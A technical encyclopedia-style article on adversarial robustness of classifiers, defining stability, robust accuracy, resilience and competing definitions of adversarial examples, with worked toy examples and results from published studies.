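# Stability and robustness of classifiers under adversarial perturbation, and their trade-off with test accuracy

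## Classifiers, perturbations and a small example

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Adversarial robustness, in the broad sense, is a classifier's ability to keep returning the right label when someone makes whatever slight change to the input does the most damage. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to calculate such changes for neural networks and simpler models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces earlier cases in spam filters to 2004.

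Bunzel (2026) observes in *VanillaBench* that papers in the field usually report two numbers for a model: the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly, and the share it still labels correctly under a standard attack. CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among the 186 models Bunzel compared labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The best classifier trained without regard to attack labels 99.5% of the unaltered images correctly. The two questions at issue are how to measure accuracy under attack and how much accuracy on unaltered images to give up for it.

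### Classifiers and their boundaries

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. ISO/IEC's international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) describes an image classifier as computing a probability for each class from this list and returning the label with the highest probability. Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary is the surface between the regions, where the two highest probabilities are equal. When an input crosses this boundary, the label changes even if the probabilities change only slightly.

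Developers fit a classifier to a training set of labelled examples and then evaluate it on a test set of labelled examples not used in the fitting. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. It depends only on which side of the boundary each input lies, not on the input's distance from the boundary.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) illustrates the difference between accuracy and robustness with a toy task. Each image contains a single bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount *a* in the vertical-line images and darker by *a* in the horizontal-line images. A classifier that adds up all the pixels and compares the total with a threshold gets every image right without using the direction of the line. For 5 × 5 images with *a*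 = 0.01, the line contributes 5 to the total in both classes, and the 25 small shifts add or subtract 0.25, so the totals are 5.25 and 4.75 and the boundary lies at 5. Every image is therefore close to the boundary, and darkening every pixel of a vertical-line image by slightly more than 0.01 changes its predicted label, even though the line is still vertical.

### Adversarial examples

The best-known case with a real photograph comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a neural network for recognising objects, labelled a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted each number in the picture by 0.007, up or down, whichever would increase the network's error. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary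 image file can record. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the pictures, notes that a human sees no change. The altered panda is an adversarial example, an input that has been altered to cause an error and that the classifier gets wrong.

Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain how such a small change can have such a large effect. If a classifier forms a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*, then shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by ε × *m* × *n*. No input moves by more than ε, but the effect grows with the number of inputs. (In the toy task above, 0.01 × 1 × 25 gives 0.25, exactly the gap between an image's total and the threshold.) Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the unaltered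 digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25. A change of a quarter of the full brightness range is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

It is less clear whether the same arithmetic explains adversarial examples in deep networks. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the resolution of the same images rises. They left open whether high-dimensional geometry and the data or the design of the networks mainly causes this.

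Random changes of the same size seldom have this effect, because their positive and negative contributions largely cancel in the sum. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), warns against treating adversarial examples as a symptom of poor resistance to noise, because random noise produces them only a small fraction of the time, while a calculated direction produces them in abundance. A test with random noise can therefore make a fragile classifier look sound. The field takes its vocabulary (attack, defence, adversary) from computer security, but an adversarial example is simply the worst case among small disturbances, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mathematics does not require anyone's intent.

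### The size of a change

A perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number, and four norms are common. An image of three pixels might have brightness values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) on a scale from 0 to 1. The perturbation (0, 0.3, −0.4) changes it to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), and the perturbation (0.3, 0.3, −0.3) changes it to (0.5, 0.8, 0.6).

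| Norm | What it measures | Size of (0, 0.3, −0.4) | Size of (0.3, 0.3, −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of pixels that differ | 2 | 3 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| ℓ2 | ordinary straight-line distance | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one pixel | 0.4 | 0.3 |

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the ℓp norm of a perturbation as the *p*-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power *p*. Setting *p* to 1 or 2 gives ℓ1 or ℓ2. As *p* grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the norm approaches ℓ∞. ℓ0 is the number of nonzero changes.

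The choice of norm can change which perturbation is larger. The second is larger under the first three norms but smaller under ℓ∞. A claim that a model withstands changes "up to 0.35" therefore has no definite meaning without a norm. That limit excludes both perturbations under ℓ2 but only the first under ℓ∞.

The limit is called the budget, written ε. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets every colour value in the image change at once by up to 8 of these steps in either direction, so a value of 128 may end up anywhere from 120 to 136. This is the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted it for a public ranking of robust models, along with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for the larger photographs in ImageNet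 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Bunzel's 2026 comparison still uses all three.

An ℓ2 budget instead limits the total size of the perturbation, but not how the change is distributed across the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change every value by about 2.3 steps, or a single value by about 128 steps.

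An input's perturbation region is the set of all its altered versions within the budget. Croce and colleagues use budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same throughout the region, so a person would still recognise a frog in every altered version of a frog image. This is a judgement about how people see images, and no norm guarantees it. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees, for instance, can change many pixel values greatly while leaving the subject obvious. Resistance to small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes is therefore a minimum requirement, and a model that meets it may still fail under a slight rotation or a shift in colour.

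### Attacks, verifiers and adversarial training

Three procedures come up throughout the literature. An attack searches the perturbation region for an adversarial example while holding the classifier fixed. If it finds none, one may still exist. A verifier proves that the region contains no adversarial example, finds one, or returns no answer. Adversarial training uses perturbed inputs, chosen afresh at each step to raise the model's loss. The loss is the numerical penalty for error that training is meant to reduce.

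### One word for several quantities

Researchers use "robustness" for quantities that can differ widely on the same model. Carlini and Wagner judge it by how easily one can find adversarial examples close to the original input. Fawzi and colleagues define it as the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. They mention an earlier definition that used the smallest perturbation that makes the prediction wrong. Brau and colleagues, who note that different communities use the terminology inconsistently, call a classifier robust at an input if its prediction is the same everywhere within distance ε of it. RobustBench ranks models by the share of inputs they label correctly under every allowed perturbation.

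Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) show in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* that a network's measured robustness can depend heavily on the definition used. They trained a network on small pictures of clothing and ran a verifier on it with several definitions. Under a definition that requires the network's output to move by no more than a fixed amount, the network was robust on 100% of the test images. Under one that requires the correct label throughout the region around the image, it was robust on 34%. Under a third, which limits the movement of the output to a fixed multiple of the movement of the input, it was robust on 0%.

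"Adversarial example" has competing definitions too. Some papers require only that the perturbation change the prediction, while others require the new prediction to be wrong. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues explain, the two definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is highly accurate and the perturbations are small, but they differ more on a model that makes many mistakes.

The terms below keep the quantities separate. "Robustness" on its own remains a loose name for the whole family.

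| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly (also "clean", "natural" or "standard" accuracy) |
| Stability | share of test inputs whose prediction is the same everywhere in their perturbation region, right or wrong |
| Robust accuracy | share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly everywhere in their perturbation region |
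| Prediction-change distance | size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction on an input |
| Adversarial distance | size of the smallest perturbation that makes the prediction wrong; zero if it is wrong already |

### Three models and ten test points

A small example shows how these quantities can differ. Suppose a test set has ten points, five in each of two classes, and the budget is ε = 0.1 in some fixed norm (the choice of norm doesn't affect the arithmetic). For each of three models, the table lists the prediction-change distance of every test point, with correctly labeled points in one column and mislabeled points in another. The distances are assumed to be exact, although for a large neural network researchers can usually only estimate or bound them.

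| Model | Distances, correctly labelled points | Distances, wrongly labelled points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.8 |
| C | five points; no perturbation changes the prediction | five points; no perturbation changes the prediction | 0.5 |

The first entry for model A means that the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction on that point has size 0.02. Model C returns the same class for every input, so it is right on the five points that belong to that class and wrong on the other five. It has no decision boundary, so no perturbation can change its prediction. Fawzi and colleagues mention the constant classifier as an example of a classifier that is robust to perturbations but has poor accuracy.

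Model A is the most accurate, followed by B and then C. But six of the nine points that A classifies correctly are within 0.07 of a point where its prediction changes, while most of the points that B classifies correctly are slightly more than 0.1 from such a change. If inputs can be perturbed by up to 0.1, which of the three models is best?

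## Stability: whether the prediction stays the same

A model's stability is the fraction of test points on which its prediction stays the same under every allowed perturbation. With a budget of 0.1, a prediction stays the same if its prediction-change distance is greater than 0.1. Model A keeps its prediction on three of the ten points, model B on eight and model C on all ten, so their stability is 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0.

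In symbols, let g be the classifier and U(x) the perturbation region of an input x. The classifier is stable at x if

g(z) = g(x) for every z in U(x).

On a test set of n inputs,

stability = (number of test inputs x at which g is stable) / n.

Neither formula uses the true label, so developers can measure stability on unlabelled inputs, such as the photographs a system receives in use. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* for networks that convert a photograph into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They applied nine kinds of ordinary edits, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes, and measured how far apart the resulting lists were. Using labels, they then found that a classifier's average accuracy on the edited photographs was roughly a linear function of this spread. They did not test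 whether the relationship also holds for adversarial changes.

Liu and colleagues also require that a measure of this kind never improve when the set of allowed changes grows. Stability meets this requirement because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. Raising the budget can therefore only lower a model's stability or leave it unchanged.

### The ISO/IEC definitions

In its 2023 standard, ISO/IEC defines stability as the extent to which a neural network's output remains the same when its inputs change. A developer can ask a closed question about stability ("is the variation under this threshold?") or an open-ended one ("what is the largest stable domain?"). For the first point of model A, the closed question might be whether the prediction is the same everywhere within 0.1, and the answer is no. The open-ended question is how far the stable region extends, and the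 answer is 0.02, the prediction-change distance.

The ISO/IEC standard applies stability to a domain, a set of possible inputs that the developer describes by its attributes, and not only to the examples in a test set. It requires a fair comparison of two networks to use the same task, the same domain, and the same objective to be proved by the criterion. A stability of 0.8 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is therefore not comparable with a stability of 0.7 under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

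ISO/IEC adds that a stability criterion relies on prior information about the expected output. The formula contains no label, but requiring the same prediction throughout a region makes sense only if someone already knows that the right answer is the same throughout it. For the same reason, ISO/IEC advises against using stability properties for chaotic systems, where a tiny change in input can correctly lead to a very different output, although it still allows using them to compare networks.

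A December 2025 ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 of the standard, which covers statistical methods, defines stability as a system's ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations". It notes that tests which only compare outputs need no annotated data. For example, a tester can randomly swap neighbouring characters in a text to imitate typing errors and check whether the output changes. The tester sets a maximum failure rate in advance and counts the system as robust if the observed rate is lower. Such a test examines only a sample of the possible perturbations, whereas the definition above covers all of them.

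### Correct and stable

*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) studies decision trees, which classify an input by checking one feature at a time with questions of the form "is this value at most 10?". The paper calls a classifier robust at an input if it labels the input correctly and is stable there.

Each test point of the running example falls into one of four groups:

| Model | Correct and stable | Correct but unstable | Wrong but stable | Wrong and unstable |
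|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Robust accuracy counts only the points that are both correct and stable, which gives 0.3 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C. Accuracy also counts the correct but unstable points, and stability also counts the wrong but stable ones, so robust accuracy can never exceed either.

The same groups give a useful identity. A point fails to count towards robust accuracy either because the classifier labels it wrongly or because the classifier labels it correctly but is unstable there. No point can do both, so the shares add up:

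1 − robust accuracy = (1 − accuracy) + share of inputs that are correct but unstable.

The left side is the robust error, and 1 − accuracy is the ordinary error. The identity gives 0.7 = 0.1 + 0.6 for model A, 0.4 = 0.2 + 0.2 for B, and 0.5 = 0.5 + 0 for C. Most of A's robust error comes from predictions that are correct but fragile, while all of C's comes from ordinary mistakes, so a developer would need to improve the two models in quite different ways. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues based their training method TRADES on this split, with an adjustable weight between the two parts.

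If a report gives a model's accuracy and stability but not its robust accuracy, a reader can still work out a range for it. Robust accuracy is at most the smaller of the two numbers and at least their sum minus 1. For model A the range is 0.2 to 0.3, and the true value is 0.3 because A's one mistake is also unstable. For model B the lower limit is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which is B's robust accuracy because none of its mistakes is unstable.

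Model A has the highest accuracy, B the highest robust accuracy and C the highest stability. C ignores its input, yet its robust accuracy is higher than A's (0.5 against 0.3). A classifier that always returns the most common class has a robust accuracy equal to that class's share of the test set, at any perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, that share is 10%. A trained model with a robust accuracy below 10% does worse on this measure than a classifier that always returns the same class.

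### Constant classifiers, stable mistakes and unavoidable boundaries

As model C shows, stability alone cannot be the goal. Model B has a milder version of this problem. Its two mistakes have prediction-change distances of 0.25, so no perturbation within the budget corrects them, and both raise B's stability score. If the distances shrank to 0.05, B's stability would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, while its accuracy and robust accuracy would stay the same. A high stability score can therefore come partly from mistakes that small perturbations don't change. These may be worse in practice than fragile mistakes, because an operator who checks whether slightly altered copies of an input receive the same label might notice A's mistake but would not notice B's.

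No useful classifier can be stable everywhere. Suppose two images have different predicted labels and the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the first image can be turned into the second in at most 32 steps, each changing every colour value by at most 8. Each image in this chain lies in the perturbation region of the one before it. If the classifier were stable at every image in the chain, the label would never change. But the two ends have different labels, so the classifier must be unstable at one or more of the images. The same argument works for any classifier that uses two or more labels on a connected space, meaning a space that does not fall into separate pieces.

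A classifier can still be stable at every input that matters. Most images in a chain from a frog to a lorry are blends that no camera would produce, so a boundary among them does little harm. A test-set stability of 1.0 is possible whenever the classes lie far enough apart, but stability over the whole input space is an unrealistic requirement. Calzavara and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for an attacker who can change only certain features, since full stability then essentially requires the classifier to ignore those features.

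One way around the problem is to let the classifier abstain. Calzavara and colleagues describe a proposal by Leino and colleagues to add a special output, ⊥, for inputs too close to the decision boundary. Any two nearby inputs must then receive the same label unless at least one receives ⊥. Calzavara and colleagues show how to convert an existing classifier so that it returns its usual label where an analysis has proved it stable and ⊥ everywhere else. With a perfect analysis, model A would answer on three of the ten test points and get all three right. B would answer on eight and get six right, and C would answer on all ten and get five right. The remaining wrong answers are stable, so abstention does not remove them.

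### Agreement on most of the region

Stability as defined so far fails if a single point in the perturbation region receives a different label. A weaker condition requires only that most points in the region receive the same label. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call a prediction stable with confidence v if a perturbation drawn at random from the region leaves it unchanged with probability at least v. This probability depends on both the region and the distribution of the perturbations. The uniform distribution is a common choice.

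Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case definitions of robustness are too strong for practical networks to satisfy, and that inputs in ordinary use do not come from an adversary. They propose a weaker condition, which requires a network to be robust with at least a stated probability over the inputs it is likely to receive.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate the probability that a random perturbation changes the prediction. They object to testing only whether adversarial examples exist near an input, because the test gives the same result for a network that fails on a tenth of the region and one that fails on a billionth. The distance to the nearest adversarial example also gives little information about how common such examples are.

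For small probabilities plain sampling is hopeless. If 2,000 random perturbations all leave the prediction unchanged, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.15% (at the usual 95% confidence level), and a failure rate of one in a hundred million would take about a hundred million samples to show up once. Webb and colleagues instead adapt a method called multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. It uses a margin that measures how close the network is to changing its prediction: the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class. The margin is negative as long as the prediction holds and reaches zero when it changes. The procedure runs as follows:

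1. Draw, say, 1,000 random points from the region and keep the tenth of them with the highest margins.
2. Copy the points that remain until there are 1,000 again, then move each copy about at random, rejecting any move that takes its margin below the level just reached.
3. Repeat until the margin reaches zero, and multiply the fractions kept.

If this takes eight rounds, each keeping a tenth of the samples, the estimated probability is 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million. The method also finds perturbed inputs that change the prediction. If none exist, it would run forever, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the estimate falls below a chosen floor and report zero. A reported zero therefore means the probability is probably below the floor, which is weaker than a proof.

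*Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) proposed a robustness measure with a sliding scale between random and worst-case perturbations. According to *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), the measure raises the loss on each perturbed input to a power q, averages over the perturbations and takes the q-th root. With q = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as q grows the largest losses dominate. If the loss is 1 on 1% of the perturbations and 0 on the rest, the measure is 0.01 for q = 1, 0.1 for q = 2, 0.63 for q = 10 and 0.95 for q = 100. Robey and colleagues object that the measure is hard to compute during training and that a given q doesn't translate clearly into how many perturbations a model withstands.

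Their own proposal, probabilistic robustness, replaces q with a tolerance ρ, the share of the perturbation region on which the classifier may be wrong. An input counts as a success if the classifier returns the true label on at least 1 − ρ of the perturbations. Because the true label enters, this is a relaxed form of robust accuracy and not of stability. Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with these results in per cent:

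| Training | Accuracy | Correct on at least 99% of random perturbations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial, with a multi-step attack | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The new method has the best score on random perturbations and loses only about half a percentage point of accuracy. Under attack, it classifies fewer than 1% of images correctly, well below the 10% that a constant classifier would achieve. It is therefore a good choice only when the perturbations are random, not chosen by an adversary. *PRBench* (2025) provides a standardised benchmark for probabilistic robustness, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) continues the work on training methods.

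### Why random tests miss adversarial examples

A network can be right on 99% of the region around an image and still have an adversarial example there. Robey and colleagues work this out for a linear classifier and perturbations drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. If the classifier must withstand every perturbation, an input has to lie at least ε from the decision boundary. If it may fail on 1% of them, the input can lie much closer, because in a space with thousands of dimensions very few random perturbations move it far towards the boundary. For an image of 3,072 values, a distance of about 4% of ε is enough.

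Sutton and colleagues proved a similar result for a whole population of inputs. In their simplest model, the inputs of each class are spread over a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The two balls overlap heavily, with their centres only slightly apart, and the classifier's boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. Suppose that n is 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and that the centres are 0.2 apart. Their formulas then give three results:

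- The classifier mislabels at most about one input in ten million.
- A perturbation of size 0.2 or less can cause an error on all but about one input in ten million.
- A random perturbation from the same range causes an error on a random input at most about twice in 100,000 tries.

All three follow from how distances behave in high dimensions. A random point in such a ball is usually far from the centre, but its displacement along any one chosen direction is typically only about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. Nearly every input is therefore about 0.1 from the boundary, give or take a few hundredths. An attacker can easily push an input across the boundary by moving it 0.2 straight towards it. A random perturbation of length 0.2 is almost entirely parallel to the boundary and moves the input towards or away from it by only about 0.004.

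The small gap between the centres affects how often random perturbations cause errors. When Sutton and colleagues instead simulated two half-balls that touch at the boundary, random perturbations caused errors at a noticeable rate, which hardly changed with the dimension. A narrow safe margin around typical inputs can therefore make random testing less informative, because the margin is wide enough to prevent errors from random perturbations but too narrow to prevent errors from an attack.

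Sutton and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in trained networks. For each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, they trained a separate network to tell the two apart. The networks averaged 94% accuracy on test images. A simple attack that followed the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) could fool them on an average of about 90% of the test images they had classified correctly, with a range across pairs from 70% to almost 100%. For each image on which the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations of about the same Euclidean length as the attack. These caused an error on at most 0.26% of the images for every pair, and on none for many pairs. Random perturbations five times as long still typically caused errors on less than 5% of the images.

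Adding random noise during training also left the networks about as vulnerable to attack as before, and large amounts of noise lowered their accuracy. The mathematical result depends on the norm, however. It concerns random perturbations of a fixed Euclidean length, and Sutton and colleagues caution that the Euclidean length of perturbations with a fixed ℓ∞ size grows with the number of dimensions, which weakens the effect.

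### Unseen neighbours of the test points

Robust accuracy, even when calculated perfectly, covers only the regions around the test inputs. Calzavara and colleagues object that a classifier will meet different inputs in use, and that a proof for one input guarantees nothing about a nearby input that could have been in the test set instead. They illustrate this with a small decision tree and two test sets of ten points each, which differ only by slight shifts of the points. The tree's accuracy is 0.9 on both sets, but its robust accuracy is 0.7 on one and 0.4 on the other. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) describes a related problem with the average distance at which predictions change. This average depends on whether the test set happens to contain easy or hard examples, so a difference between two classifiers may be weak evidence that one is more robust.

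To test this on real data, Calzavara and colleagues replaced every row of a test set with a random nearby row, repeated this 100 times and compared the highest and lowest robust accuracy. On a diabetes dataset, the robust accuracy of a conventionally trained group of seven trees ranged from 0.630 to 0.701 at the largest shift. That range is weak evidence, because the test set has only about 154 rows and sampling error is about 0.04. The Cod-RNA dataset, with nearly 12,000 test rows, gives firmer evidence. Robust accuracy there ranged from 0.650 to 0.686, a spread many times the sampling error of about 0.004, while accuracy ranged only from 0.768 to 0.775.

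Resilience is a stricter measure than robustness. A classifier is resilient at a test input if it is robust there and also stable at every point in a chosen neighbourhood of the input. The second condition requires only stability because the neighbours' true labels are unknown. Resilience over a test set is the share of inputs at which the classifier is resilient, and it can never exceed robust accuracy.

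Calculating resilience means proving stability at infinitely many points. Decision trees make this manageable because they divide the input space into boxes. Calzavara and colleagues first identify parts of the space where the tree is certainly stable, without using the test set, and then check whether the neighbourhood of each test input lies inside them. This gives a lower limit on resilience. For an upper limit, they take the worst result among 100 random neighbours of each test input.

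On Sensorless, a dataset with 48 features, two decision trees differed far more in resilience than in robust accuracy. Both were of depth seven (up to seven questions in a row) and labelled every unaltered test row correctly. The conventionally trained tree had a robust accuracy of 0.933 but an estimated resilience of only 0.399 to 0.401. The tree trained to resist attacks had a robust accuracy of 0.999 and an estimated resilience of 0.993. Most of the conventional tree's robust accuracy therefore depended on exactly where the test rows lay. This is the most extreme case in the results. For many of the other models, the gap between robust accuracy and estimated resilience was around 0.06 or less.

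The attacker in these experiments could change one feature by a large amount, whereas the neighbourhood allowed small changes to all features at once. If both use the same norm, and the neighbourhood contains all points within η of the test input, then resilience equals robust accuracy at the larger budget ε + η, apart from exact ties. Let d be the distance from the input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. The distance from any neighbour to a change in prediction is at least d − η, and it is exactly d − η for a neighbour on the straight line to that nearest point. The classifier is therefore resilient at a correctly labelled input if d is greater than ε + η, and not if d is smaller. This lets a developer measure resilience with existing tools, which is useful because Calzavara and colleagues' preliminary experiments suggest that their own analysis may not scale to images of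 even 784 pixels.

In the running example, let ε = 0.1 and η = 0.025. Model A's resilience is 0.3, the same as its robust accuracy, because its three stable points are all at least 0.30 from the nearest change in prediction. Model B's resilience is also 0.3, but its robust accuracy is 0.6, because only three of its correctly labelled points are more than ε + η = 0.125 from such a change.

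## When a changed prediction is a mistake

Any changed prediction lowers a classifier's stability, and any prediction that differs from the original label lowers its robust accuracy. Both measures assume that the correct label is the same throughout the perturbation region. If someone alters a picture of a 3 until people read it as a 5, the correct prediction becomes "5", and a classifier that still answers "3" is mistaken.

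*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts existing definitions by what they compare the new prediction to. Let g be the classifier, c(x) the true label of an input x, and z an altered version of x.

| Definition | The prediction on z is an error if | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted instance | g(z) ≠ c(x) | the true label of the original input |
| Prediction change | g(z) ≠ g(x) | the classifier's prediction on the original input |
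| Error region | g(z) ≠ c(z) | the true label of the altered input |

Under each definition, the risk is the share of inputs whose perturbation region contains an error. The corrupted-instance risk is 1 − robust accuracy, and the prediction-change risk is 1 − stability. The error-region risk does not correspond to any measure discussed so far.

### A three that may become a five

A handwritten 3 turns into a 5 if its upper vertical stroke moves from the right side to the left. Some alterations only smudge the stroke and leave the digit a 3, while others move it far enough to make a 5.

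| True label, before → after | Prediction, before → after | Corrupted instance | Prediction change | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 3 | 3 → 5 | error | error | error |
| 3 → 3 | 5 → 3 | no error | error | no error |
| 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | error | no error | no error |
| 3 → 5 | 3 → 3 | no error | no error | error |
| 3 → 5 | 3 → 5 | error | error | no error |

The top row is the familiar adversarial example, for which all three definitions give the same result. In each of the other rows, one definition differs from the other two. The last two rows matter most in practice, because a classifier passes both common tests when it misses the new stroke and fails both when it reads the new digit correctly.

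(The table judges single alterations. A perturbation region also includes the unaltered input, so an input that the classifier mislabels from the start always adds to the corrupted-instance and error-region risks.)

If no allowed alteration changes the true label, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions coincide. If the classifier also labels the original input correctly, all three definitions coincide.

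### The case for the error region

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the altered input. A perfect classifier, with g = c everywhere, has an error-region risk of zero. Under the other two definitions its risk can be high, because its prediction changes whenever the true label does.

The definitions can also give very different numbers for an imperfect classifier. In one of Diochnos and colleagues' experiments, each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the right answer is "yes" if certain bits, say 20 of them, are all 1. A classical learning algorithm starts with the strictest rule, which requires all 100 bits to be 1, and drops a requirement whenever a "yes" example in the training set violates it. Only about one string in a million is a "yes", so a training set of 7,232 strings almost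 never contains one, and the algorithm keeps the strictest rule. That rule is nearly always right, because it answers "no" to almost every string and the right answer is almost always "no".

An attacker has to turn every 0 into a 1 to change the rule's prediction, which takes about 50 changes. Making the rule wrong takes only about 10, because the attacker only has to change the zeros among the 20 relevant bits. The right answer is then "yes", but the rule still answers "no". The rule therefore looks five times as robust under the two common definitions as under the error-region definition.

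Diochnos and colleagues also proved a limit for uniformly random bit strings that holds for any classifier and any true labelling. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings of length n, an attacker can raise its error to 50% by changing at most 1.52√n bits per string. For long strings, 1.17√n is enough. With n = 10,000, that is 117 bits, or about 1.2% of the string. Raising the error to 99% takes about twice as many.

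The proof starts from the set of strings that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker who may change r bits succeeds on every string within r changes of this set, so the attacker's success depends on how fast the set grows as r increases. By a theorem from the 1960s, the slowest-growing set of a given size is a ball, which is all strings within a certain number of changes of a central string. If the centre is all zeros, the ball contains every string with at most a certain number of ones. A random string of n bits has n/2 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. A ball that holds 1% of all strings therefore ends 2.33 standard deviations below the average. To cover half of all strings, it must grow by that distance, just under 1.17√n.

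The result shows that such alterations exist, but not that an attacker can find them efficiently. Diochnos and colleagues also caution that no bound of this kind yet covers realistic distributions of images. Still, the result shows that switching to the error-region definition doesn't automatically make an imperfect classifier robust.

### Why benchmarks use the original label

Benchmarks such as RobustBench nevertheless compare predictions with the original label, because a test set has one label per image and nobody has labelled the altered versions. An attack that takes 100 steps on each of 10,000 test images produces a million altered images. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that the broad definition of an adversarial example, as any input built to make the classifier wrong, has proved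 difficult to work with because it requires a human judgement about every input. Researchers therefore allow only small perturbations and assume that the original label still applies.

In the chapter *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, Liu (2026) works mainly with the original label for the same reason. Liu gives each definition its own symbols and warns that confusing the definitions has led to claims that only appear to contradict each other.

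| Compared with | Share of inputs that pass | Smallest perturbation that causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| True label of the original | Ã ("robustness accuracy") | Δ̃ |
| Prediction on the original | A* ("robustness") | Δ* |
| True label of the altered input | Ā | Δ̄ |

Δ̃ is the adversarial distance, and Δ* is the prediction-change distance. Ã and A* resemble robust accuracy and stability, but they apply to one specified alteration of each input, such as a particular kind of noise, rather than to the worst alteration in a region.

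### Liu's relation

With A for ordinary accuracy, Liu states a relation between the three shares:

Ã = A(2A* − 1) + (1 − A*).

It is easy to derive for two classes. A classifier can be right about an altered input in two ways. Either it was right about the original and kept its prediction, or it was wrong and changed it. (With only two labels, a wrong prediction that changes must become right.) Therefore

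Ã = P(right and unchanged) + P(wrong and changed).

If being right and keeping the prediction are independent, the probabilities multiply:

Ã = A × A* + (1 − A)(1 − A*) = A(2A* − 1) + (1 − A*).

The only stated assumption in Liu's theorem is that the true labels and the predictions are each spread evenly over the classes. The proof also makes an unstated independence assumption, that right and wrong predictions are equally likely to change.

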